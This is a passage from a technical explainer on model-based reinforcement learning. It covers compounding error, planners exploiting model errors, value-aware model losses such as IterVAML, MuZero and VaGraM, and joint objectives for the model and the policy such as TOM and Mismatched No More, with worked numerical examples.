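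$$e\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{h-1})$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, it never exceeds $2e$, however long the prediction is. After 50 steps, it reaches $50e$ with $\rho = 1$ and exceeds $1{,}100e$ with $\rho = 1.1$.

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) found the same pattern in experiments. Neural networks were trained on 100 trajectories from a simple linear system, whose stability was varied. When the system was stable, the error soon levelled off. Accuracy fell quickly as the system approached instability, and once it was unstable, the errors grew too fast to plot. The paper concludes that the system's own dynamics affect long-range error more than the model's design does. Its absolute error figures are less informative, because the effect of the actions changed at random between trajectories and no model could learn it. Without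 the actions, the error was about 100 times smaller.

Two models with the same one-step error can also differ greatly over many steps. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrates this with a small video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point per shot and gains 10 for a hit, plus 10 more if the hit is in line with the target's bullseye. The bullseyes slide back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the middle will move. It can predict everything else perfectly.

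The model with the lowest possible one-step error was almost useless for planning, even though a player can score well without aiming for bullseyes. Its first wrong prediction about a bullseye produced an image that the real game never shows. The model had never trained on such images, so its next prediction contained more errors, and within a few steps the targets tended to disappear. Another model from the same family made the same mistakes on real images but still made sensible predictions when given the impossible ones, so it was useful for planning.

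Talvitie's remedy trains the model to predict the real next state from its own flawed outputs. It works less well in random environments. If a real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails, every later step counts as an error in training, even if the model is perfect.

The survey *World Models* describes compounding error and objective mismatch as reinforcing each other, because a model that leaves out what matters for control also drifts further over long predictions. However, compounding error does not explain every failure. Singh traced LeWorldModel's trouble with distant goals to the score its planner used rather than to the model's predictions.

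### Exploitation by the planner

A planner compares many options and picks the one with the highest predicted return, which favours options whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose the true returns of 1,000 plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction for each plan has an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the highest prediction will be about 4.6, but the plan with that prediction will have a true return of only about 2.3, while the best of the 1,000 plans would have returned about 3.2. The model overestimates the chosen plan's return in about 999 of 1,000 such searches, although it overestimates the returns of only half of all plans.

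In general, if true returns have standard deviation $\sigma$ and errors have standard deviation $\tau$, the real part of the winner's apparent lead is on average

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

When the prediction noise is as large as the real differences between plans, half of the winner's predicted lead is real, but only a tenth is real when the noise is three times as large. Searching more plans makes the predictions more misleading. In the equal-noise case, searching a million plans instead of 1,000 raises the winner's predicted return to about 6.9 and its true return to 3.4. The wider search still finds a better plan here because the errors are equally large for every plan.

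Choosing the plan with the highest predicted return can do real harm when the model is much worse at predicting some plans than others. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 990 of the plans and 10 for the other ten, which lead to situations the data barely cover. The planner picks one of those ten about 99 per cent of the time. The highest prediction among them is around 15, but their true returns average about zero. A planner restricted to the 990 familiar plans would have earned about 3.2. Ross and Bagnell describe the same danger in learned control, where a model can badly underestimate the cost of regions with little data and so draw the new policy towards them.

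*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar effect in world models. The researchers treated the recorded outcome of an action as the goal and searched for nearby alternative actions. The model could give an alternative a lower cost than the recorded action, even though the alternative ended farther from the goal in the physical simulation.

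Model errors can also mislead methods that learn a value function from simulated experience. Dyna adjusts the value of a real state towards the value of the simulated state that follows it. If that simulated state cannot occur in reality, no real experience corrects its value, and the error spreads to real states. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) calls this the hallucinated value hypothesis and compares four designs. Three of them update the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. The fourth, which runs the model backwards and avoids such updates, seemed more robust to model error.

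*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or gives them all the same return. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise together and the rankings are identical. Restricting the choice to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem. The theorem also covers a true and a learned reward function in the same environment, which earlier work had already shown.

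A reversed pair may involve only a trivial difference in return, so the theorem alone does not predict bad outcomes. The paper therefore also asks when reversals larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ are impossible. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is enough that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is again the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. With $\delta = 0.07$ and a tolerance of 1 point of return, this allows an effective horizon of just under 4 steps, and the paper's exact formula allows just under 5. A horizon of 100 steps requires $\delta$ to be about 0.0001. These are again worst-case limits, and actual reversals may be much smaller.

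### The data shift as the policy changes

A model's average error depends on the states used to measure it, and a new policy visits different states from those in the training data. Suppose the model is badly wrong in a region that makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data. Those mistakes add almost nothing to the training error, but if the new policy spends half its time in that region, they count 500 times as much.

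Ross and Bagnell build this ratio into a performance guarantee. For a policy $\pi$, let $c_\pi$ be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the training data. Their limit on lost performance multiplies the training error by the average of two such ratios, one for the new policy and one for the policy they compare it with. The engineer cannot know the new policy's ratio before computing that policy, and the ratio has no upper limit if the policy reaches states that the data never include. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions is often the safest choice, but then the guarantee weakens as the environment grows.

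Their alternative adapts DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm. It takes half of each new batch of data from the current policy and half from the original exploration data, refits the model to everything collected so far, and computes a new policy. The guarantee then no longer depends on the ratio for the new policy.

Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger with one-off fitting on a simulated helicopter, using three sources of exploration data: points near the desired trajectory, flights by an expert controller, and the same flights with extra noise. In each of two hovering tests, one-off fitting worked well with only one of the three sources, while DAgger eventually worked well with all of them. A third method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled. DAgger's gain is good evidence that data shift causes some of the mismatch, because DAgger changed which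 transitions the model learned from but still trained it on prediction error. However, DAgger guarantees a good policy only if some model in the chosen family predicts the combined data well, so it does not solve the problem of limited capacity.

### When accuracy is enough

All of these failures require errors that remain after training. Classical system identification assumed a correct model family and enough coverage, and under those conditions maximum likelihood eventually removes the errors a planner could exploit. Ross and Bagnell split the model error into two parts. One comes from having too few samples and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ transitions, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data. The other comes from the model family and is zero when the family includes the true dynamics. In the two-coordinate example, a model large enough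 to predict both coordinates would have zero error and lead to the right action every time.

A Bayesian argument also supports one-step training, even when data are scarce. Wei and colleagues trace it to work by Duff and by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible environment and updates these probabilities after each transition. If the environment has finitely many states, the learner only needs to count how often each action in each state led to each next state. The one-step data therefore contain everything relevant to choosing actions, and training with a separate task-aware objective would not provide any more relevant information.

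The argument applies to a learner that keeps all of these probabilities, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood keeps only the best-fitting model. This difference affects exploitation. In the example with ten poorly predicted plans, a Bayesian planner given the size of the errors would divide each of those predictions by about 101. The apparent return of 15 would shrink to about 0.15, and the planner would choose one of the familiar plans.

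Exact Bayesian planning is intractable in most problems because the planner has to consider how each future observation would change its probabilities. With two actions and ten possible next states, looking 20 steps ahead means considering $20^{20}$ sequences, or about $10^{26}$. Practical methods approximate the uncertainty instead, for example by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. The Bayesian argument also holds only if the true environment is among those the learner considers possible, so it does not apply when the model is too small to represent that environment.

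*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* challenges the importance of accuracy in a different way. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested how much a perfect model would help value expansion, which estimates an action's value by adding up rewards over $H$ simulated steps and using a learned value function for the rewards after that. On five simulated control tasks, they compared a learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. They tried values of $H$ from 0 to 30, with nine random seeds.

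The learned model performed only slightly worse than the perfect one, with a barely visible difference on most tasks. Almost all versions reached their best performance at a horizon of about five steps. Longer horizons did not improve it further and sometimes reduced it, even with the perfect model, so compounding error could not be the reason. When the researchers used the simulated steps to update the policy directly, training often became unstable over long horizons. Retrace, which uses recorded experience and no dynamics model, did about as well as the versions that used simulated steps to train the value function.

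These results suggest that return can stop rising with accuracy because something other than the model now limits it. Palenicek and colleagues' learned models were already good, so they do not claim that poor models are harmless. They also left out Dyna-style methods, which treat simulated transitions like real ones. For those methods, a perfect model would provide unlimited correct experience, so better accuracy could still bring large gains.

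## Can a dynamics model be trained to predict values instead of states?

Yes, and MuZero, one of the best-known planning agents, learns its model this way. Training on values beats maximum likelihood mainly when the model is too small for its environment or when the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. It is harder to keep stable, so many recent agents also train the model to predict states or their encodings.

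The idea follows from how value-based planners use a model. To judge action $a$ in state $s$, they add the reward to the discounted average value of the next state:

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat M(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]$$

The planner's update depends on the next state only through its average value. If a model gets this average right for every state and action, the update is the same as with the true dynamics, even if the predicted states look nothing like the real ones. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call it overkill to fit a full model of the next state by maximum likelihood.

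### Guarding against the worst case

Nobody knows $V$ when training starts, since finding it is the purpose of planning. Value-aware model learning (VAML), the method that Farahmand and colleagues proposed, therefore considers a whole class $\mathcal F$ of value functions that the planner might use. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\ \sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2\ \Big]$$

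For each state and action in the data, the supremum picks the function for which the model's error is largest.

A follow-up paper, Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), relates this loss to likelihood. If no function in $\mathcal F$ exceeds $V_{\max}$ in absolute value, the error in the average value is at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 14 when $V_{\max}=100$ and the KL divergence is 0.01. A close enough fit therefore guarantees a small value error, but a model can have a small value error without fitting closely. For example, if $\mathcal F$ contained only constant functions, the value error would be zero for every model, however large the KL divergence.

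The earlier two-coordinate example shows that the choice of $\mathcal F$ matters a great deal. In that example, the model can predict either a background of ±10, which has no effect on the task, or a position of ±1, which sets the reward. If the reward on arrival counts towards the next state's value and $\gamma=0.99$, the best policy's value function is the position plus 99. The losses are then as follows.

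| What the loss compares | Loss of the background model | Loss of the position model |
|---|---|---|
| States (least squares) | 1 | 100 |
| Worst case over all functions with slope at most 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Worst case over such functions of the position only | 1 | 0 |
| The best policy's value function | 1 | 0 |
| A constant value function | 0 | 0 |

The VAML loss selects the position model when it uses the right value function, but it leads to the same mistake as least squares when $\mathcal F$ contains all functions of limited slope, because some of those functions depend on the background. Minimising the loss then amounts to minimising the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this distance weights errors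 by their effect on value only if the measure of distance between states is relevant to value.

The supremum is also hard to compute. Farahmand and colleagues derived a gradient for linear value functions and models from a standard statistical family, but finding the worst-case value function is difficult with neural networks. Using the worst case is conservative too, because it ignores what the agent has already learned about $V$.

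### Using the current value function

Farahmand removed the supremum in 2018 with an iterative version, IterVAML. It relies on value iteration, which starts from a rough value function and improves it by applying the update above over and over. To carry out round $k$ correctly, the model only has to give the right average for the current estimate $\hat V_k$. The new loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat V_k(s'_i)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot|s_i,a_i)}\big[\hat V_k(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

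In each round, the agent collects new transitions, refits the model with this loss, uses it to update the value function once, and then acts on the improved estimate. Farahmand proved that the squared value error in one round is at most the lowest error possible within the model family plus a term that shrinks as the number of transitions $n$ grows. This term shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$, and more slowly for more complex families. He did not test the algorithm in practice.

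IterVAML avoids a hard search, but its loss depends on a value estimate $\hat V_k$ that changes during training. As the last row of the table shows, a constant $\hat V_k$ gives every model a loss of zero, so the model learns nothing. Farahmand starts value iteration from the reward function, which is enough to select the position model immediately in the two-coordinate example. But in a task where nearly every state gives no reward, the reward function is also almost constant.

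### Choosing which policies and functions matter

A model can also be fitted to several value functions at once. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough for a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ and a chosen set of functions $\mathcal V$. Write $\mathcal T_\pi v$ for the result of one value update with the true dynamics and policy $\pi$, and $\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi v$ for the same update with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment if the two agree for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. When no available model achieves this, the training loss is the total disagreement:

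$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\big\|\mathcal T_\pi v-\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi v\big\|$$

Grimm and colleagues calculated how much freedom this leaves. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free numbers. A model that must be correct for two independent policies and three independent functions has at most 140. Each further independent function lowers this limit by 20, so with ten functions only the exact model is left.

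One policy per action, the one that always chooses that action, is enough to cover all policies, because every other policy is a state-by-state mixture of these. The functions are harder to choose. If the agent's value function is a weighted sum of fixed features, the features themselves are sufficient. No such shortcut exists for neural networks, and Grimm and colleagues used randomly generated networks.

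A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped the separate set of functions and required only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its true value function. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, many models can meet this condition, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. In the two-coordinate example, such a model can predict anything for the background if the policies ignore it. A model that values all policies correctly also ranks them correctly, so it meets the condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets for being unexploitable.

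### MuZero

MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. It encodes an observation, predicts how the encoding changes with each action, and estimates rewards, values and promising moves from the result. Its training doesn't require the encoding to reproduce the board or screen.

To train the value estimate, MuZero feeds $m$ recorded actions into the model, which arrives at a predicted encoding $\hat s_m$. It then compares the value of $\hat s_m$ with an estimate from the real trajectory, made of the next $b$ rewards and the value of the state after them:

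$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat V(\hat s_m)-\big[r_m+\gamma r_{m+1}+\dots+\gamma^{b-1}r_{m+b-1}+\gamma^{b}\,V_{\text{tar}}(s_{m+b})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V_{\text{tar}}$ is a separate copy of the value network that supplies the targets. The formula comes from *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to group several methods into one family. Setting $b=0$ gives IterVAML with a single sampled prediction, while setting $m=0$ removes the model and leaves ordinary model-free value learning. TD-MPC, a line of agents for continuous control, uses $b=1$.

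MuZero thus avoids IterVAML's need for a value function from elsewhere, because one loss trains the encoder, the model and the value function together. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues interpreted MuZero as a form of value equivalence and suggested that its strength may come from covering many policies and many functions. Their 2021 paper showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A modification based on this analysis improved MuZero's Atari results slightly but significantly.

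### Weighting errors by the slope of the value function

In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) used a simulated pendulum to investigate why IterVAML worked poorly with neural networks. A linear model trained stably, but a network with 16 hidden neurons fitted the first value function well and then diverged rapidly once the value function changed. The network had learned to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach. The value function had never been trained on these states, so its output there was arbitrary, but it happened to equal the value of the real next state. After the value function's next update, the two values no longer matched, and the model's predictions were too far from the real states for it to recover.

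Their remedy, VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. It assumes that the prediction $\hat s$ is close to the observed next state $s'$, so that the slope of $V$ at $s'$ gives the difference in value:

$$V(\hat s)-V(s')\ \approx\ \nabla V(s')^{\top}(\hat s-s')$$

Squaring this is not enough, because errors in different coordinates can cancel. If the slopes are 3 and 1 and the errors are 1 and −3, the estimated difference is $3-3=0$, although the prediction is far off. VaGraM therefore squares each coordinate's contribution before adding them up:

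$$\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\Big)^2(\hat s_j-s'_j)^2$$

The same errors now give a loss of $9+9=18$. This loss is ordinary least squares with a separate weight for every coordinate of every transition. In the two-coordinate example, the background has slope 0 and the position has slope 1, so the position model again has the lower loss, 0 compared with 1. Lambert and colleagues' reweighting gave each transition a single weight, so it could not have weighted the two coordinates differently.

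VaGraM still depends on a good value function, and its approximation suits environments with little randomness. The slopes can also become very large, so Voelcker and colleagues had to cap the largest 5 per cent. They also had to train the value function partly on real data to keep errors in the model and the value function from reinforcing each other early on.

### When the loss favours the wrong model

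The 2025 paper by Voelcker and colleagues identifies a flaw in these losses when the model's predictions are random. The purpose of IterVAML is to match average values, but training often compares the value of one sampled prediction $\hat s$ with that of one observed state $s'$. The expected loss is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big[V(\hat s)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

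The first term is the error that training should remove. The second penalises a model for being random, even when the environment is equally random. No model can change the third. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated because, even with plentiful data, the model that minimises it can have the wrong average value.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance.

| Value of the predicted state | Average | Expected loss | Expected loss after correction |
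|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The loss is lower for a model that always predicts a value of 0.5 than for one that reproduces the true distribution. Both models have the right average and would lead to the same update, so by the paper's definition this is not a mistake. But if no state is worth exactly 0.5 and the nearest one is worth 0.4, the loss is still lower for a model that always predicts that state than for the true distribution. This is a mistake, because the model's average is wrong.

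The correction draws $k\ge 2$ predictions, averages their values, and subtracts the part of the loss that comes from the model's own randomness:

$$\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(\hat s_i)-V(s')\Big)^2-\frac1k\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[V(\hat s)\big]$$

The factor $1/k$ before the variance comes from the paper's proof, but the formula in its main text omits it. Averaging predictions without subtracting the variance helps only slowly. In the example, the true distribution beats the model that always predicts 0.4 only with more than 25 predictions per transition.

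MuZero has a further problem because it trains the value function with the same loss. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, and the model samples them with the correct probabilities. The sampled and observed states are independent, so half the time the loss compares the value of one state with a target from the other. The correct values give an expected loss of 0.5, whereas assigning 0.5 to both states gives 0.25. The loss therefore favours the wrong values, which would leave a planner unable to tell a good state from a bad one. Subtracting a variance term doesn't fully solve this, because it only makes the average over A and B correct. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and ordinary value learning for the value function.

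The paper states that these losses are uncalibrated "as normally used", but it also notes that most earlier work used deterministic models, and its analysis finds the losses calibrated for those. It proves that a deterministic model can be sufficient even in a random environment if the states form a connected, bounded space and values change continuously across it. Some state then has exactly the average value of the possible next states, and the model can predict that state. An earlier paper, *λ-AC* (2023), attributed MuZero's bias to randomness in the environment, whereas the 2025 paper attributes it to randomness in the model.

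### Where value-aware training helps

Training a model to predict values helps most clearly when the model cannot represent everything about its environment. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of their models on two small grid tasks and cartpole, trained them on data from random actions, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood on all three tasks, and the advantage was largest under the tightest limits.

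Voelcker and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They replaced only the model loss in MBPO, a Dyna-style algorithm. With the usual four-layer model of 200 neurons per layer, VaGraM and maximum likelihood performed alike. With two layers of 64 neurons, the policy trained with the maximum-likelihood model could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM achieved almost the same return as with the larger model.

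The results with smaller networks exaggerate the benefit of value-awareness, because part of VaGraM's lead over the baseline comes from the type of model. The baseline predicted a probability distribution, while VaGraM predicts a single state. When Voelcker and colleagues trained single-state models with plain least squares, the small models also did much better than the baseline, though they became unstable in longer training and still did worse than VaGraM.

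An experiment that added unpredictable, irrelevant coordinates to Hopper's observations gives clearer evidence. With 5 of these distractors, VaGraM and maximum likelihood both did well. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward than maximum likelihood, and least squares on single-state models also failed. With 20, neither VaGraM nor maximum likelihood could balance the robot reliably, because the value function could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant coordinates.

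The advantage disappears on standard benchmarks with full-sized networks. VaGraM matched maximum likelihood on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, but was unstable on the four-legged Ant. Normalising the value function stabilised it on Ant but lowered performance on HalfCheetah. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a bug in the original experiments.

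Other studies are more favourable. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the earlier failures partly to outdated value estimates. Once this was fixed, value-aware losses outperformed two standard algorithms in some environments. *λ-AC* found IterVAML stable when the model predicts encodings instead of raw states, which suggests that some of its bad reputation is due to the networks used with it.

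A related approach aims at the policy instead of the value function. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the gradient of its return, so policy-aware model learning fits the model to reproduce that gradient:

$$\big\|\nabla J_M(\pi)-\nabla J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big\|^2$$

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) predicts that both value and policy information will help most when the model is too small for the environment. But there is less evidence for policy-aware losses. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues judged that neither these losses nor several related methods had shown strong results beyond toy problems.

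### Why strong agents mix losses

A value-aware loss teaches the model little until the value function is informative, which can take a long time if rewards are rare. Later agents in MuZero's line, and TD-MPC2 (2024) in continuous control, therefore add an auxiliary loss that works from the first transition. If $\varphi$ is the encoder and $f$ the model, a common form is

$$\big\|f(\varphi(s),a)-\varphi(s')\big\|^2$$

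The auxiliary loss is again a prediction loss, but its target is the encoding of the next state, which the value loss also shapes. The two losses can conflict. In a random environment, the auxiliary loss pushes a deterministic model towards the average encoding, whose value may differ from the average value. For example, if the encoding is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the value is the square of the encoding, the average encoding is 0, which has value 0, but the average value is 1. The conflict disappears only if the value function is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

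The combination nevertheless works better than one would expect from its parts. The 2025 study tested agents based on TD-MPC on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks, which are among the hardest in their benchmark. IterVAML did as well as or better than MuZero's loss when trained with the auxiliary loss. Without it, IterVAML trained stably but learned almost nothing useful on the humanoid tasks. The variance correction clearly improved MuZero's loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference elsewhere.

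Deterministic models with IterVAML did best overall on the humanoid tasks. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. Randomness may have helped by making it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model. The main comparison covers only value-aware losses, all combined with the auxiliary loss, so it does not measure how much the value-aware part contributes.

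Dreamer, another prominent line of agents, keeps likelihood training. Its world model learns to reconstruct images and to predict its own encodings, and the policy then trains inside that model. Reconstruction provides a detailed target at every step, whether or not the agent has found a reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), however, such a world model violates the value-aware principle whenever images contain a lot of detail unrelated to the reward, although the practical effect depends on the task.

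Researchers had not settled on one loss by 2026. In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues chose TD-MPC over Dreamer as their baseline because Dreamer's model needed more compute to run and had not performed strongly in continuous control. They also cited earlier studies in which reconstruction could combine poorly with value prediction. These reasons are not a direct test of the two approaches.

### The cost of ignoring the rest

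A model trained on values can be useless for a different task. Suppose the model in the two-coordinate example has enough capacity for both coordinates. With maximum likelihood training, it would learn both. The value-aware loss, however, is zero once the position is right, so a model trained on it may never learn how the background changes. Suppose the reward then changes to +1 when position and background have the same sign and −1 when they differ. A planner using the likelihood-trained model picks the right action every time and earns a return of 100. With the value-trained model, it may do no better than chance and earn 0.

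The stored transitions still contain the background, so the agent can refit the model without new experience. But it can no longer plan for a new goal immediately.

The same problem can arise within a single task, because the value function changes whenever the policy improves. The pendulum network that diverged after an update is an extreme case. Grimm and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical example. If a model is correct for every deterministic policy except the only optimal one, it may undervalue that policy, and the planner will then choose a worse one. Adding more policies and functions to the training loss protects against such errors, but it also limits how much detail the model can ignore, and ignoring detail was the reason for training on values.

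## Can the model and the policy be trained on one objective?

In theory, the model and the policy can be trained on one objective. Researchers have derived such objectives, and they work as intended in small problems. On larger control tasks, the same researchers usually drop or approximate part of the shared objective, and nearly all the measured gains are in simulation.

Wei and colleagues sort the 46 papers they review into four families. The most common is value equivalence, which trains the model to predict values, as MuZero does. Distribution correction keeps the likelihood objective but reweights the transitions. Control-as-inference frames control as inferring which trajectories would solve the task, which gives the model and the policy a single objective. Differentiable planning trains the model by passing an error signal back through the planner. Wei and colleagues think all four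 share the principle that the model and the policy should both be optimized for return in the real environment.

### Weighting the data by the current policy

*Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) motivates its method, TOM, with the example of a car learning to drive on a road through rocky ground. The car's early policy is mostly random, so it fills the dataset with transitions on the rocks. A model trained by maximum likelihood keeps using capacity to fit those transitions long after the policy has learned to stay on the road.

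TOM compares footprints. The footprint $d^\pi_M(s,a,s')$ is the discounted share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on each transition under dynamics $M$. If all rewards are positive, then up to a constant,

$$\log J_M(\pi)\ \ge\ -D\big(d^\pi_{\hat M}\,\|\,d^\pi_M\big)+\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\hat M}}\big[\log r(s,a)\big]$$

where $D$ is a divergence at least as large as the KL divergence. The model's job is to shrink the first term, so that the policy leaves the same footprint in the model as in reality. The policy's job is to raise the second.

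Measuring the model's footprint directly would mean running the policy inside the model, where errors compound. Ma and colleagues avoid this by adding a term that keeps the footprint close to the stored data. The problem then reduces to weighted maximum likelihood, in three steps:

1. Train a classifier $c$ to tell the current policy's transitions from the rest of the stored data. The latest 1,000 transitions stand in for the current policy. The quantity $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ then measures relevance: it is 1.4 for a transition that gets $c=0.8$, and −2.2 for one that gets $c=0.1$.
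2. Train a function $\tilde Q(s,a)$ that carries relevance backwards along trajectories, much as a value function carries reward. It keeps the footprint consistent, so that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it.
3. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, giving each transition a weight that increases with $\log\frac{c}{1-c}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\tilde Q(s',a')]-\tilde Q(s,a)$.

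TOM requires only the policy's own recent behaviour, whereas the 2020 reweighting by Lambert and colleagues requires an expert trajectory. Because its weights don't depend on the task reward, TOM also works before the value function is informative.

The road-and-rocks test shows the mechanism under favourable conditions. Ma and colleagues fitted a linear model, which can describe the road but not the rocks, to data from random driving and a few expert trajectories. TOM earned far more reward than MBPO, whose model fits all data equally. But they gave TOM one of the expert trajectories to treat as the policy's own data.

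The tests on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, gave no such help. TOM did best on four of the five simulated robots, each tested with four seeds. On Humanoid, the hardest, it earned at least 60 per cent more reward than MBPO. PMAC, which simply gives recent data more weight, learned faster at first on the two easier robots but finished lower. TOM often gave older transitions more weight than newer ones, so recency is an imperfect guide to relevance. Each score is the best average return reached so far in training, so a later collapse would not show.

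TOM derives the training problems for the model and the policy from one bound, but it doesn't optimise the whole bound jointly. The policy also affects the bound's first term but is never trained on it. The paper treats the second term as the ordinary return, even though that term contains the logarithm of the reward. AMPL, a related method for fixed datasets, also penalises the policy for going where the model differs from reality.

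A transition can also matter because it affects how the policy should change. *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search* (2019), or GAMPS, weights the likelihood by the size of the policy gradient. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that collected the data. As Wei and colleagues present it, the model maximises the average over recorded trajectories of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\prod_{m=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_m|s_m)}{\pi_b(a_m|s_m)}\right)\left(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla\log\pi(a_l|s_l)\big\|\right)\log\hat M(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

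The product measures how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. The inner sum is large when small changes to the policy's parameters would have changed those actions. A transition gets a high weight if the current policy would plausibly reach it and could still learn from it. GAMPS estimates the policy gradient from recorded trajectories and uses the model only to compute the values in that gradient, which limits the error from an inaccurate model.

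In a small grid world, GAMPS estimated the gradient accurately even with a model that took the action but not the state as input. On two MuJoCo tasks, it achieved higher final returns than maximum likelihood and two classical model-free algorithms. However, its weights are products of probability ratios, which can become very large over long trajectories. If the current policy takes with probability 0.9 actions that the old one took half the time, ten such steps multiply the weight by 357, and a few trajectories can dominate the fit.

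### One lower bound for both

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on literally the same quantity. They treat a trajectory's return $R$ as the probability that the trajectory solves the task. For a single decision, the derivation takes one line:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{M}[R]=\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[\frac{M}{\hat M}R\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[\log R+\log\frac{M}{\hat M}\Big]$$

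The equality reweights outcomes drawn from the model so that they count as often as they would in reality. The inequality is Jensen's: averaging logarithms never gives more than the logarithm of the average. Over a whole trajectory, the bound becomes the return inside the model with a modified reward,

$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\log r(s,a)+\log\frac{M(s'|s,a)}{\hat M(s'|s,a)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

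The middle term lowers the reward for any transition more common in the model than in reality. A policy therefore gains nothing from exploiting a transition that occurs only in the model.

An earlier joint method, VMBPO (2020), looks similar but leaves out the logarithm of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues show that it maximises the exponentiated return, which for a small positive constant $\eta$ is approximately

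$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta R}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

This is an upper bound on the expected return, and it encourages the policy to take risks. For example, the policy might have to choose between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 1 or 8 with equal chance, for an average of 4.5.

| Score | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
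| True expected return | 5 | 4.5 |
| VMBPO's objective, with $\eta=1$ | 5 | 7.3 |
| Lower bound with an accurate model | log 5 = 1.61 | 1.04 |
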